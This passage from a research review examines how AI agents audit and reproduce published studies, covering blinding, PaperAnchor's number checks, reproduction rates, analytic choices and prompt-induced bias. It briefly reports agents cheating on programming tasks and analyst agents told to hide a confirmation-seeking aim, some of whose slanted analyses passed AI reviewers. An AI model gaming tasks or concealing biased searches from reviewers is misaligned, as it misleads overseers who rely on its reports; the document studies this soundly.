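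The third step is often the hardest, because the remaining details can reveal a hidden name. A mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS, and a company's size and sector can identify a giant such as Apple. Hiding a name can also remove information that the analysis needs. For example, the ending "-mab" in a drug's name shows that the drug is an antibody.

In alignment studies, the names to hide are mostly those of models and experimental conditions. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* includes a pilot in which seven model judges scored answers to 58 questions with and without knowing which model had written them. Knowing the names made a negligible difference on factual questions but a significant one on geopolitically sensitive topics. An auditor of Vaid's data could work with "Model A" and "Condition 1" until it had recorded its results. It would then need the real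 names to check model versions and settings. A transcript can still reveal which model produced it if the model mentions its own name.

### PaperAnchor: auditing numbers without their derivations

*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), a study of AI agents that write research papers, provides the most detailed evidence on partial blinding. Nguyen and Bagci took ten repositories with public raw results, removed the papers and had Claude models write and revise new ones. All the repositories were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised the results. Nguyen and Bagci then randomly sampled 300 of the 1,192 numbers that the agents had added or changed in the 40 finished drafts.

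Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each audited all 300 numbers against the raw data. They saw the printed numbers but not the writers' "recipes", short Python functions that calculate each number. Nguyen and Bagci also told them not to accept prose notes in the repository as evidence. Both models judged 13 numbers wrong and 193 correct, and they disagreed about nine. At least one model classed each of the other 85 as a setting, a convention or not a claim.

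One person then recalculated 122 of the numbers by hand without seeing the models' verdicts. These were the 13 that both models had flagged as errors, the nine they disagreed on, 24 that both had passed but an automatic check had flagged, and 76 that had passed everything. A second person repeated 50 of the calculations and agreed on 47. The humans found 16 errors: ten of the 13 that both models had flagged, four of the nine disputed numbers, and two that both models had passed. Accepting a flag from either model, rather than requiring both, would have caught 14 of the 16 errors instead of ten, but with eight false alarms instead of three.

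Most of the errors were small. One draft gave a change of −3.05% as −3.0%. Another reported 48 of 200 episodes as 48 percentage points instead of 24. A third included two variants of other series in its count of 14 data series.

PaperAnchor's automatic check reruns the writer's recipe and tests whether the result rounds to the printed number. The recipe must read unaltered raw data and may not contain the printed number. For this comparison, the writing models added their recipes after finishing the drafts.

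Nguyen and Bagci also tested audit agents that read a whole draft and its repository. Some gave each number a probability of being wrong. In the rows marked "matched", Nguyen and Bagci chose the cut-off for flagging a number after the agent had given its probabilities, so that, according to the two models' labels, the agent wrongly flagged no more numbers than the recompute check did.

| Checker | Errors caught (of 16) | False alarms |
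|---|---|---|
| Recompute check | 14 | 27 |
| Opus audit agent, matched | 12 | 10 |
| Opus audit agent, 50% cut-off | 9 | 3 |
| Sonnet audit agent, matched | 9 | 10 |
| Sonnet audit agent, flags only | 4 | 0 |
| Both blind model audits agreeing | 10 | 3 |
| Search for matching stored values | 3 | 8 |
| Recompute check or matched Opus agent | 16 | 31 |

These false alarms were counted among the 122 numbers, which included everything that any checker had flagged, so they do not give a false-alarm rate for all numbers. When judged by the two models' labels instead, the recompute check caught 12 of the 13 errors and wrongly flagged 24 of the 193 correct numbers. The matched Opus agent caught 11 and wrongly flagged 16. There may also be errors that nobody found. The humans found none among the 76 numbers that had passed every check, but this is compatible with an error rate of up to about 4%.

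The recompute check missed two errors because the recipe calculated something slightly different from what the sentence meant, as with the 14 series. The Opus agent left some numbers off its list, missed rounding errors, and gave the −3.0% figure only a 5% chance of being wrong. The recompute check relies on the writer's own derivation and the agent starts from the data, so it makes sense to use both.

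### What happened when auditors saw the recipes

An earlier audit in the same project hints at what hiding the derivations achieves. Sonnet auditors, this time able to read the derivations, checked numbers that the recompute check had flagged and reported 40 errors. A blind re-audit without the derivations disagreed with 17 of them. In about ten of the 17, the first auditor had followed the derivation of a related quantity, such as a rate with a different denominator, and reported the printed number as wrong because it didn't match.

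Here, the auditor that read the authors' derivation made false accusations instead of overlooking mistakes, which is the failure one might expect. The audit covered only numbers that the authors' recipes had failed to reproduce, so it was much better suited to revealing false accusations than missed errors.

Nguyen and Bagci's comparison was also not randomised. They re-audited contested cases, and any second audit would have overturned some of those verdicts by chance. The auditors saw the printed numbers both times, so the blinding was only partial. The comparison supports hiding the authors' derivations but provides no evidence about hiding their results.

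### Reviewers that see only the paper

Nguyen and Bagci also tested reviewers that had the authors' conclusions but no data. Three Claude models reviewed 60 recent papers in several versions, including one with five altered numbers that contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews of that version quoted at least one of the altered numbers, but the average score fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points out of 100, depending on the model. For comparison, two reviews of the same unaltered paper differed by 2.0 to 4.8 points.

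Nguyen and Bagci conclude that the reviewers saw the errors and barely penalised them. Their measure does not fully establish that the reviewers saw the errors, because it would also count a review that believed a wrong number and repeated it in its summary. In a pilot, models that saw the original and altered papers side by side preferred the original in about nine of ten comparisons, so they could spot the errors when they could compare versions. The planned main test was inconclusive. It required a reviewer to deduct at least ten points when the experiments and all the tables were removed from a paper, but none did, and Haiku, the smallest model, deducted almost nothing.

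An audit should therefore report specific discrepancies instead of an overall score. The timing of the check also matters, and Nguyen and Bagci examined it in another experiment. They planted 138 errors in 24 papers, 96 of which made the paper's own method look better. A Sonnet writer then revised all 24 papers under each of seven arrangements, starting from the same planted errors each time.

| Arrangement | Planted errors left per paper |
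|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 |
| Recompute check available if the writer chose to run it | 2.96 |
| Random refusals of edits, with no check | 2.71 |
| Opus audit at the end | 0.12 |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0 |
| Automatic refusal of edits that fail the check | 0 |
| Numbers filled in directly from the recipes | 0 |

The automatic messages worked as well as refusing edits and took fewer than half as many steps. They also worked when the prompt told the writer not to weaken the paper's headline results, and with two other Claude models as writers. The optional check was less predictable. With it, Haiku left 0.83 errors per paper and Opus left none.

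The automatic checks were tested under favourable conditions, because every planted error was in a number that already had a correct recipe. They would not catch a recipe that calculates the wrong thing. An outside audit might, but only after the paper is finished. The Opus audit at the end also led the writer to change 14 numbers that the recipes supported, although 13 of those changes came from one dispute about which models to count.

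### The missing trial

No published trial appears to vary only whether an AI auditor sees the authors' conclusions. The closest experiments tested judges, reviewers and analysts under other conditions, and their results are mixed.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that earlier verdicts influence models. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a low "prior score" chosen at random. Seven gave lower scores when they saw it, by up to 0.71 points, and a warning to ignore it did not reduce the shift. In a separate classification task, an earlier wrong label prevented 48% of error corrections and changed about 10% of correct judgements to wrong ones.

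The average shift was 0.05 points for code review, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers. Auditors that calculate their own answers might resist a reported figure in the same way, but nobody has tested this. They may be more easily swayed when deciding how many problems to report. In an example from *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o found one error in a passage when the prompt suggested no number. When the prompt suggested six, it reported exactly six, and the extra five were trivial or imaginary.

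Other experiments suggest that hiding context makes little difference. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models look for 150 planted errors in 30 programs and documents. Withholding the original requirements changed the reviewers' F1 score, which combines recall and precision, by +2.2, +3.0 and −0.2 points for three models. Song did not test whether these changes were significant. A reviewer in a fresh session scored 28.6%, while one that had the whole conversation in which the work was produced scored 27.1%, but this difference was not significant.

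In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data of published studies with the full paper, the paper without its methods section, or only the abstract. The agents came close to the published effect size in 24%, 24% and 22% of studies, respectively. If seeing the printed results had strongly influenced the agents, those with only the abstract should have come close clearly less often. But the abstract-only agents also had less information about how to do the analysis, and every agent saw the claim it was testing. Telling agents to support the claim or to be sceptical of it changed the rate by only four percentage points.

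A trial of blinding could start with completed alignment experiments that have full records. The researchers would plant one error in each study and write up the resulting false finding, leaving a second set unaltered to measure false positives. Some errors should favour the authors' hypothesis and others should count against it, because hiding the conclusion may help more with the first kind. The same model would audit each study twice, in separate sessions with the same tools and budget. One auditor would see the authors' conclusions from the start, and the other only after recording its results. Both would then read the paper and submit a final list of errors, so that the blinded auditor could also find overclaims. The judges should not know which auditor wrote each list.

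The researchers should also ask each blinded auditor to guess the published result before it opens the data. A guess much more accurate than the plan allows would suggest that the result leaked or that the auditor had memorised the paper.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose blinding raises recall from 60% to 70%, and 30% of the planted errors are caught by only one of the two auditors. By the standard formula for paired yes-or-no outcomes, the trial would then need about 233 studies with a planted error to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

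A cheaper experiment could measure the influence of the reported figure directly. Auditors would analyse the same data after seeing a false published figure, which would be too high for half of them and too low for the rest. Then

pull = (average result after the high figure − average result after the low figure) / (high figure − low figure)

A pull of 0 would mean that the auditors ignored the figure, and a pull of 1 would mean that they reproduced it. This version needs no planted errors, so it could use any study with complete files.

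## Reproducing published results with AI agents

Before anyone can measure how far a published figure shifts an auditor's result toward it, the auditor has to be able to compute a comparable figure from a folder of files. Researchers have tested whether agents can do this mainly on social science and medical studies, and most of those agents could read the paper they were checking. People rarely do such checks themselves. As *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) explains, everyone benefits from verification, but the person doing it spends a lot of time on work that is hard to publish and professionally risky.

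### From files to a comparable number

Holtdirk and colleagues tested agents on published social-science studies. Each agent receives a one-sentence claim, the data and usually the paper, but not the original analysis code. It typically opens the data, chooses the variables and a statistical test, writes and runs its own code, and submits a test statistic. A program then converts that statistic to a common scale and checks whether it is close enough to the published one. Any of these steps can go wrong even if the original study contains no mistake.

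The agent may be unable to read the data, or the data may have changed since the authors used them. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had an agent reproduce 20 papers based on SEER, an American cancer registry. The registry dropped Detroit from its releases in April 2022, so nobody can rebuild some of the older patient groups exactly from the current files.

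Choosing the variables is harder, because a claim that X increases Y rarely specifies which participants to include, how to measure Y, or what to control for. Holtdirk's team told the agent to commit to one reasonable analysis, but two competent analysts following that instruction can get different numbers.

Code can run correctly and still give a different answer from the paper's because the agent used different software. Some of the cancer papers relied on Joinpoint, a National Cancer Institute program that the agent did not have, so it wrote an approximation. An agent can also reach a usage limit before it finishes. Holtdirk's team stopped each run after 100 messages or five dollars.

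The common scale is usually Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. For a t-test, the standard conversion is

r = t / √(t² + df)

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

where t is the test statistic and df, the degrees of freedom, is slightly less than the sample size. With t = 2.5 and df = 98, d is about 0.51.

Holtdirk's team reviewed all 20 runs, out of 6,300, that gave a d above 10. In nine of them, the agent had reported a rank sum of 15 as a z-score, which produced a d of about 40,000. In another nine, the conversion had used 1 degree of freedom instead of the much larger correct value. The second mistake is more worrying because it would turn the d of 0.51 above into a d of 5, which is absurd for most social science but too small to trigger the review.

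An audit of a single alignment study can compare cheating rates or odds ratios directly. Researchers need to convert them to a common scale only when they pool results from many studies.

### How close is close enough

Holtdirk's team counted an effect as recovered if it came within 0.05 of the published d. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues counted a number as reproduced if it was off by at most 5%, and as close if it was off by more than 5% but no more than 10%.

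A fixed margin of 0.05 is easier to meet for small effects, because it is half of a d of 0.1 but only a twentieth of a d of 1. This probably explains part of why Holtdirk's agent recovered about 30% of effects below 0.5 but only about 15% of larger ones.

With percentages, a relative tolerance can also give different verdicts depending on which outcome is reported. Suppose an auditor of Vaid's data found that 91% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, where Vaid reported 94%. The figures differ by about 3% in relative terms, so the result counts as reproduced. If both had reported the share of agents that stayed honest, the figures would be 9% and 6%, a relative difference of 50%, and the audit would have failed. For rates, it is safer to set the tolerance in percentage points, and to do so before unsealing. Group size also matters, because relabelling one submission in a group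 of 68 moves the rate by about 1.5 points.

The mean of several runs can match a published result even when none of the runs do. Holtdirk's team ran the agent five times on each study and took the mean. If three runs gave 0.3 and two gave 0.5, the mean of 0.38 would count as recovering a published effect of 0.4, although no run came within 0.05 of it. An audit should therefore report every run.

Rerunning ordinary statistical code on the same data should produce exactly the same numbers, but this is not a realistic expectation when the analysis uses a language model, such as a model judge that labels transcripts. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) proposes "ε-reproducibility", which requires results to agree only within a small margin, ε. It argues that exact agreement would mean little, since an equally plausible model or a slightly different setting would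 probably change the results much more. If tiny changes to the input produce very different results, the analysis is unstable, and a looser tolerance would hide the instability.

A model can also become unavailable. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that an agent audit of papers at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, found four that depended on models since taken offline. If the authors saved the judge's labels, an auditor can still check everything calculated from them. If they saved the transcripts, a different judge can label those again.

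### Agents and people on the same papers

The first version of the study by Holtdirk and colleagues, from June 2026, covered 76 published studies. The agent failed to produce a usable effect size for seven. It recovered the published effect in 41% of the other 69 and reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original authors in 96%. Human analysts had achieved 34% and 74%, respectively.

Counting the seven failures as misses lowers the agent's rates to about 37% and 87%. Its lead on effect sizes then shrinks to about three percentage points, or two papers, but its lead on conclusions remains large.

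The human analyses came from an earlier project in which at least five teams re-analysed each of 100 papers, with each team using its own methods (The New York Times, 2026). Holtdirk's team later enlarged its study and reported that the human analysts and the agent had analysed the same papers and could read them in full. The humans could pursue any analysis they could defend, while the agent was instructed to let the paper's methods section guide its choice of sample, variables and model.

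That alone could explain the agent's lead. An analyst who follows the authors' methods will usually get closer to their result than one who prefers different methods, whichever of them is right. The agent's effect sizes correlated more strongly with the authors' (0.46) than with the human analysts' (0.11).

The agent could also see the published result, although it was told not to copy it. The team looked through the agent's reasoning and found no sign of copying. Removing everything but the abstract had also barely changed the recovery rate.

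The 96% is a weaker result than it looks. The agent could choose from three conclusions: the same as the original study, no clear effect, or the opposite effect. An agent that always chose the first would have scored 100% without opening the data. A proper test needs to include some studies whose conclusions are known to be wrong. Effect sizes are harder to match without analysing the data, so the 41% is better evidence of what the agent can do.

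The enlarged study covers 180 papers, and the agent's results are worse. It produced an effect size for 169 of them, recovered the published effect in 24% and reached the same conclusion in 80%. For the 82 that people had also analysed, its rates were still 40% and 95%, which implies rates of about 9% and about two-thirds for the other 87. The agent was therefore compared with people only on the papers where it did better, and nobody knows how people would have done on the rest.

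The human scores also changed, to 28% for effect sizes and 83% for conclusions. Adding a few papers could not have raised the conclusions score from 74% to 83%, so Holtdirk's team must also have changed its scoring or its selection of papers. The team does not claim that agents are better than people at this work, and the results would not support that claim.

### Why reproductions fail

When an agent fails to reproduce a published number, the fault could lie with the agent, the data, the paper's description of its methods, or the authors. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) narrowed this down by using 48 papers whose results people had already verified as reproducible. The researchers masked the values in the published tables and had the agent fill them in. A program compared the tables cell by cell, and a further step traced each discrepancy to its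 source. The researchers call the best agents "quite successful", but because of how they chose the papers, the result cannot show how often agents would succeed on papers in general.

Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested an AI agent on 20 cancer papers that were not already known to be reproducible. They split the papers into 2,190 claims, each containing one number or one qualitative statement. The agent read each paper and the registry's documentation and wrote its own code. It reproduced 77.4% of the claims, came close on 3.5% and failed on the remaining 420. The researchers classified every failure. Results varied widely between papers, from 187 of 188 claims reproduced in a study of bone cancer survival to 64 of 120 in one on cervical cancer.

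A language model then sorted the 420 failures by cause, and the team reviewed its diagnoses against the saved evidence.

| Cause of failure | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data unavailable, or probably revised since | 251 | 60% |
| Errors by the agent | 48 | 11% |
| Analysis not fully specified in the paper | 47 | 11% |
| Original software unavailable | 28 | 7% |
| Cause unresolved | 26 | 6% |
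| Suspected errors in extracting or grading the claim | 20 | 5% |

The agent departed from the reported method or comparison in 25 of its 48 errors and selected the wrong patients in 13.

The table has no row for errors by the papers' authors. Any such errors must be among the unresolved cases or filed under another cause. An author who used the wrong population figures, for example, could be mistaken for one who used figures that the registry later revised.

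An alignment study with complete, frozen files should avoid most of the data problems. That would leave 169 failures in this set, 68 of which (40%) were suspected or confirmed mistakes by the agent or the grading system. So even with good files, a failed reproduction is weak evidence of an error in the study until someone has checked the auditor's work.

The 77.4% also depended on a lot of human preparation. The team assembled 39 data tables and 40 manuals and other documents, and often found that something was missing only when it tried to reconstruct a particular analysis. A blinded auditor might carry on with the wrong population table because it can't see the published incidence rate, which would reveal the error. Whoever prepares the auditor's files should therefore test them for completeness first.

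Another part of the same project came closer to a blinded audit. Two agents received a research question from each paper, along with the data and documentation, and wrote their own reports. One of the 40 reports covered a different period from its paper. In the other 39, a model judge found nothing that contradicted the papers' central conclusions. This is encouraging, but a broad conclusion is much easier to match than a number. The agents may also have known the answers from their training, since half of the papers were the most cited ones the team could use.

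### Rerunning the code of 4,452 economics articles

In the largest of these projects, the AI mainly reruns the original code and compares the output with the published findings. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) uses replication packages, the data and code that economics journals require authors to publish, for articles in five leading journals. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of 4,452 articles (78%), including those in appendices.

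A discrepancy here is a mismatch between what the workflow calculates and what was published. The 3,460 figure is the number of articles with such mismatches, whether or not they would change a conclusion, so it does not show how many articles have consequential errors. Schwartz and colleagues say that the workflow does not aim to evaluate articles and that the project is unfinished, particularly for the values in appendices.

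An article can contain hundreds of numbers, so many articles are likely to have at least one that doesn't match the reproduced value, even if mismatches are rare. If each number had an independent 1% chance of a mismatch, 78% of articles with 150 numbers would contain at least one.

Studies that counted differently give a much more favourable picture:

- Brodeur, Mikola and Cook (2024), in *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, report on human checks of 110 papers in economics and political science, which found more than 85% of results fully reproducible by computer.
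- *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an AI workflow that checked at most three estimates per paper. It succeeded for 87% of 92 studies, and incomplete materials explained the failures.

The economics workflow may have flagged more because it compared more numbers, applied a stricter rule or raised false alarms. People could find out which by checking a random sample of its flags.

Schwartz and colleagues found that removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100% in 963 of 1,908 articles. This is a sign of fragility, but it does not mean that the authors made a mistake. An estimate close to zero can double after a trivial change, and an article with many estimates is likely to contain such an estimate.

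### Metacheck: the same check without AI

Recomputing a result does not always require a language model. Lakens (2026), in *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck*, presents a module that does it with ordinary code. The module looks for common faults, such as data files that the authors forgot to share, file paths that work only on their own computer, and missing software libraries. It also runs the analysis and tries to establish whether the code produces every result in the manuscript. (A companion module can optionally use a language model to work out which files belong to which study.)

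Lakens demonstrates the module on two versions of a classroom experiment in which students named the ink colour of words such as "red" printed in green. In the good version, every number in the manuscript comes directly from the analysis. Lakens built faults into the bad version. Its results are typed in by hand, the code for some of them is missing, and the script crashes before the last analysis. The shared data also include a value that the supposed authors removed without saying so.

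An AI auditor that wrote its own analysis could work around the crash and the missing code, whereas a tool that only runs existing code could at best report them. Because of the removed value, both would calculate results that differ from the published ones, with nothing in the data or code to explain why.

The module needs the authors' code, so in a blinded audit it belongs at the adjudication stage. It can run on the user's own computer, so an unpublished manuscript never has to leave that machine. One setting runs each script in a sealed container with no internet access and a default time limit of ten minutes. An AI auditor that runs other people's code needs the same protection.

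The demonstration does not measure the module's accuracy, because Lakens wrote both papers. Scienceverse, the project that distributes Metacheck, warned that an alpha version would produce false positives and negatives "at unknown rates" and told users to check any results.

### Errors that reproduce perfectly

When a blinded auditor works from the plan and gets the published number, that number probably isn't the result of a typo, a miscount of runs or a coding error, because an independent analyst would be unlikely to reach the same number through a different mistake. This argument is weaker if both analyses rely on the same language model.

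Recomputation is even weaker evidence. Brodeur and colleagues report coding errors in about a quarter of the studies they examined, excluding minor problems such as missing packages. If their reproduction rate of more than 85% also refers to whole papers, at least one paper in ten both reproduced fully and contained a coding error.

Even a fully independent analysis can reach the wrong conclusion if it starts from wrong labels. Suppose that half the agents cheat in each of two conditions, and that the model judge catches 90% of the cheats in the first but only 60% in the second, where the cheating is subtler. If the judge never labels honest work as cheating, the reported rates will be 45% and 30%. Every auditor who starts from those labels will find a 15-point difference that doesn't exist, and a larger sample will only make it look more certain.

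A flawed design is even harder to detect from the numbers. Vaid's Experiment 3 would reproduce perfectly even though its conditions were mismatched. Collecting new data under the same conditions would repeat the flaw, just as a replication with the same judge would repeat the judge's labelling errors.

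## Telling errors from defensible analytic choices

A gap between an audit and a published result can arise because the authors made an error, the auditor made an error, the two made different but defensible choices, or the authors departed from their preregistered plan without saying so. The size of the gap is a poor guide to which explanation is right, because a coding mistake and a reasonable disagreement about which runs to count can move a result by the same amount.

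### One plan, two conclusions

Two valid analyses of the same data can disagree. In an invented example, researchers test whether a warning makes agents cheat less on programming tasks by running 100 agents with the warning and 100 without it. Their plan says they will exclude incomplete runs but does not define "incomplete", so two analysts could follow the plan, exclude different runs and reach different results.

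Four runs in each group crash. Another 30 agents with the warning and 6 without it stop and explain that they cannot do the task honestly. The original analysis excludes only the crashes. The auditor takes "incomplete" to mean that the agent submitted no code, so it also excludes the agents that stopped. An ordinary test comparing two proportions then gives these results.

| Excluded runs | Runs left | Cheated with warning | Cheated without warning | p-value |
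|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 192 | 18 of 96 (19%) | 31 of 96 (32%) | 0.03 |
| Crashes and agents that stopped | 156 | 18 of 66 (27%) | 31 of 90 (34%) | 0.34 |

The authors report that the warning works, while the auditor, which excludes agents that submitted no code, finds no clear effect. Neither has broken the plan or made a coding error. The authors probably have the better argument, because the warning seems to make agents stop before submitting, and excluding those agents hides one of the ways it prevents cheating. But the auditor's analysis is also legitimate, since it measures how often agents cheat when they do submit code. A sentence in the plan saying whether to include agents that submit no code would have prevented the disagreement.

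### Finding the choice that matters

After unsealing, whoever adjudicates can work through five steps:

1. Rerun the authors' code and check that it gives the published numbers.
2. List every choice on which the two analyses differ, such as exclusions, labels, outcomes and statistical tests.
3. Start from the auditor's analysis, change one choice to the authors' version and rerun it. Change it back before trying the next one.
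4. Do the same from the other end, starting with the authors' analysis.
5. For each choice that moves the result, read what the original plan says about it.

Suppose the auditor's software in the example had also applied a continuity correction, a small adjustment that some programs make by default. The auditor's p-value would then be 0.44. Removing only the correction lowers it to 0.34, but switching only to the authors' exclusion rule lowers it to 0.047. In the authors' analysis, adding the correction raises the p-value from 0.03 to 0.047, while switching to the auditor's exclusion rule instead raises it to 0.34. The exclusion rule therefore explains the disagreement, and nobody needs to argue about the correction. Testing the changes from both analyses is useful because some choices matter only in combination.

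The plan's wording then narrows down the explanation.

| The plan on this choice | What the files show | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The auditor did something else | Error by the auditor |
| Clear | The paper describes the planned method, but the authors' code does something else | Error by the authors |
| Clear | The authors' code and paper both use another method, and the paper does not mention the change | Undisclosed departure |
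| Vague or silent | One method is wrong for reasons that would hold whatever the result | Error by whoever used it |
| Vague or silent | Both methods are defensible | Two valid analyses |

This procedure will not catch a bad method that the plan clearly prescribes, because the authors and the auditor will both use it and agree.

When the plan is vague, someone has to judge which methods are defensible, preferably without knowing which result each one gives. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao did this for ten published management, finance and economics papers. One agent listed the choices involved in each paper's analysis. Before anyone calculated an estimate, a second agent rated every option on whether it was justified by theory, statistically valid and different enough from the other options. It rated 952 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid.

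These ratings depend partly on the rater. When another company's model repeated the exercise, the two models agreed on 221 (66%) of the 334 options both had considered. A finding that a method is indefensible should get a second opinion, ideally from a person who knows the field.

When an alignment study has saved its transcripts, an auditor can also test the choice of prompt for the model judge by rewording it and checking whether the labels change.

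### RegCheck: comparing the plan with the paper

Reviewers seldom compare papers with their preregistered plans. In *RegCheck*, Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024) reports that, across 300 studies, plans often lacked detail and undisclosed departures from them were frequent.

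RegCheck is a free tool that does much of the comparison between the plan and the paper. It converts both to plain text, and the user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size, exclusions or main outcome. For each item, the software splits both documents into short passages and finds the most relevant ones, mainly by comparing numerical representations of their meaning but also by matching keywords. A language model then reads these passages and chooses one of three verdicts: deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. By default, it judges each item in a separate call, so a mistake about the hypotheses does not affect its verdict on the sample size. The report links each verdict to the original passages.

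Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial. The plan excluded patients with a kidney-function score below 30, but the paper excluded those below 45. The paper also replaced the planned main outcome, the change in blood sugar, with the share of patients who got below a threshold. RegCheck flags both changes. It also flags the sample size, because the trial planned to enrol 300 patients and enrolled 212, even though the paper explains that recruitment was slow. If it cannot find a planned outcome in the paper, it returns "insufficient evidence", since the result might be in a supplement.

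A flag is therefore only a reason to examine the departure. According to Scienceverse, differences between planned and actual sample sizes are among the most common departures, and some involve a single data point. A departure matters if it made the test less severe, meaning less likely to expose a false claim. In uniAKTUELL's *Transparency in clinical trials*, Cummins says that authors are free to report something they did not plan to look for, provided they say so.

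Cummins and colleagues have not yet published accuracy figures for RegCheck. It seemed generally very accurate to them in their own tests, but they warn that it can miss real deviations and flag false ones. They plan to test whether it agrees with human raters as often as the raters agree with each other, and whether it finds inconsistencies planted in artificial documents.

The closest available measurement is for a different tool. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* describes a language-model system that compares the outcomes registered on ClinicalTrials.gov with the results posted there. The system detected changed outcomes with 97% recall and 95% precision. The registered outcomes and posted results come from the same registry, so they are probably easier to match than a loosely worded plan and a paper.

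RegCheck needs the paper, so a blinded audit can use it only after unsealing. It also compares documents without examining the data, so if the paper in the invented example included the phrase "excluded incomplete runs, as planned", RegCheck would have no basis for reporting a deviation.

### How often human analysts disagree

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel and colleagues, 2026) measured how much published findings depend on who analyses the data. For each of 100 studies, at least five analysts tested one of the study's claims, and each reported one main result. The project supplied the human results for Holtdirk's comparison.

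Of the 504 re-analyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Every analyst reached the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half did for 80.

The disagreement was concentrated in certain studies. If each analyst had independently had a 74% chance of agreeing with every claim, all five would have agreed on only about 22% of claims. Analysts unanimously supported 47% of claims from experiments, compared with 27% from observational studies. This is mildly encouraging for alignment research, which consists largely of experiments, but the sample came from the social and behavioural sciences.

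Lack of skill does not seem to explain the disagreement. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert, or whose work other analysts rated more highly, did not agree with the original results more often. Aczel and colleagues still cannot rule out that some re-analyses were weak. The analysts had read the papers, which may have pulled them towards the published results, but they may also have wanted to find something new.

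A single blind run that disagrees with a study is weak evidence of an error. Suppose that one study in ten has an error that invalidates its conclusion, and that an auditor disagrees with 90% of those studies and 26% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 studies, the auditor would disagree with 90 flawed ones and 234 sound ones, so only 28% of its disagreements would involve flawed studies.

Aczel and colleagues think preregistration would help with one problem, that the original effects were larger on average than the re-analysed ones (a mean Cohen's d of 0.73 against 0.49), because a plan stops authors from picking the most flattering analysis. But they expect it to do little about how much results vary between analysts, because choosing one method in advance does not make the alternatives wrong.

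A blinded auditor has less freedom than analysts who choose their own methods, because it must follow the preregistered plan. A more detailed plan leaves less room for disagreement. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a test in which AI agents received the documented method of one human team that had studied red cards in football. The agents could depart from the method where they saw good reason, but their estimates clustered around the team's. The test used a single method, so it shows only that a detailed description can be enough to bring estimates close together.

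### What a prompt can do to an AI analyst

In their main experiment, Bertran and colleagues had agents test three hypotheses, including whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. They told the agents which quantity to estimate but left the rest of the analysis open. They also varied the prompt:

- A sceptical prompt told the agent that it suspected the hypothesis was false.
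- A neutral prompt expressed no view.
- A positive prompt told the agent to assume that the hypothesis was true.
- A confirmation-seeking prompt asked for an exhaustive search for the strongest defensible evidence in favour.
- The most extreme prompt added that the agent must keep this aim out of its report and reach it by any means.

A separate AI auditor read the full transcripts of all 4,946 runs and passed 67% of them. It rejected more than half of the runs with the two confirmation-seeking prompts and just over a fifth of the others. Depending on the hypothesis, the share of runs that supported it was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most extreme prompt than with the sceptical one. Bertran and colleagues do not make clear whether that range covers all the runs or only those that passed, but they report that the screening narrowed the gap without closing it. The sceptical and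 positive prompts gave fairly similar results, so a mild hint about the expected answer had little effect.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that even a mild hint can shift agents' estimates. They gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, but told all of them to analyse the data rigorously and asked none for a particular result. On the immigration question, the gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after they shuffled the immigration figures, which removed any real relationship.

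An AI reviewer from a different company passed 137 of the 160 final analyses (86%), with no significant difference between the two sides. Three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses without knowing that AI agents had written them or what the agents had been told to believe. A majority passed 31 (78%). The human reviewers often disagreed, with an agreement score of only 0.30 where 1 is perfect, so a pass does not prove that an analysis was sound. Still, the high pass rates show that reviewers cannot rely on a description of the final method to spot a biased search.

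According to the logs, each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results. The gap grew as they decided what to try next, and again when they chose a result to report. In one case, two agents saw essentially the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent took it as consistent evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them.

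The two projects may have reached different conclusions about mild hints because Miao and colleagues made every agent try 100 models and pick one, which gave a small bias many chances to affect the result. Letting agents choose what to estimate was probably not the main cause, because the gap remained when Miao and colleagues also fixed what the agents had to estimate. The projects also used different models and measured different outcomes, so the explanation is uncertain.

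The hypotheses in a plan can also be a mild hint, so a blinded auditor should settle its main analysis before it sees any estimates and label everything it tries afterwards as exploratory. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish the exact prompts behind any AI-generated analysis, and an audit should publish its own.

### Running the audit many times

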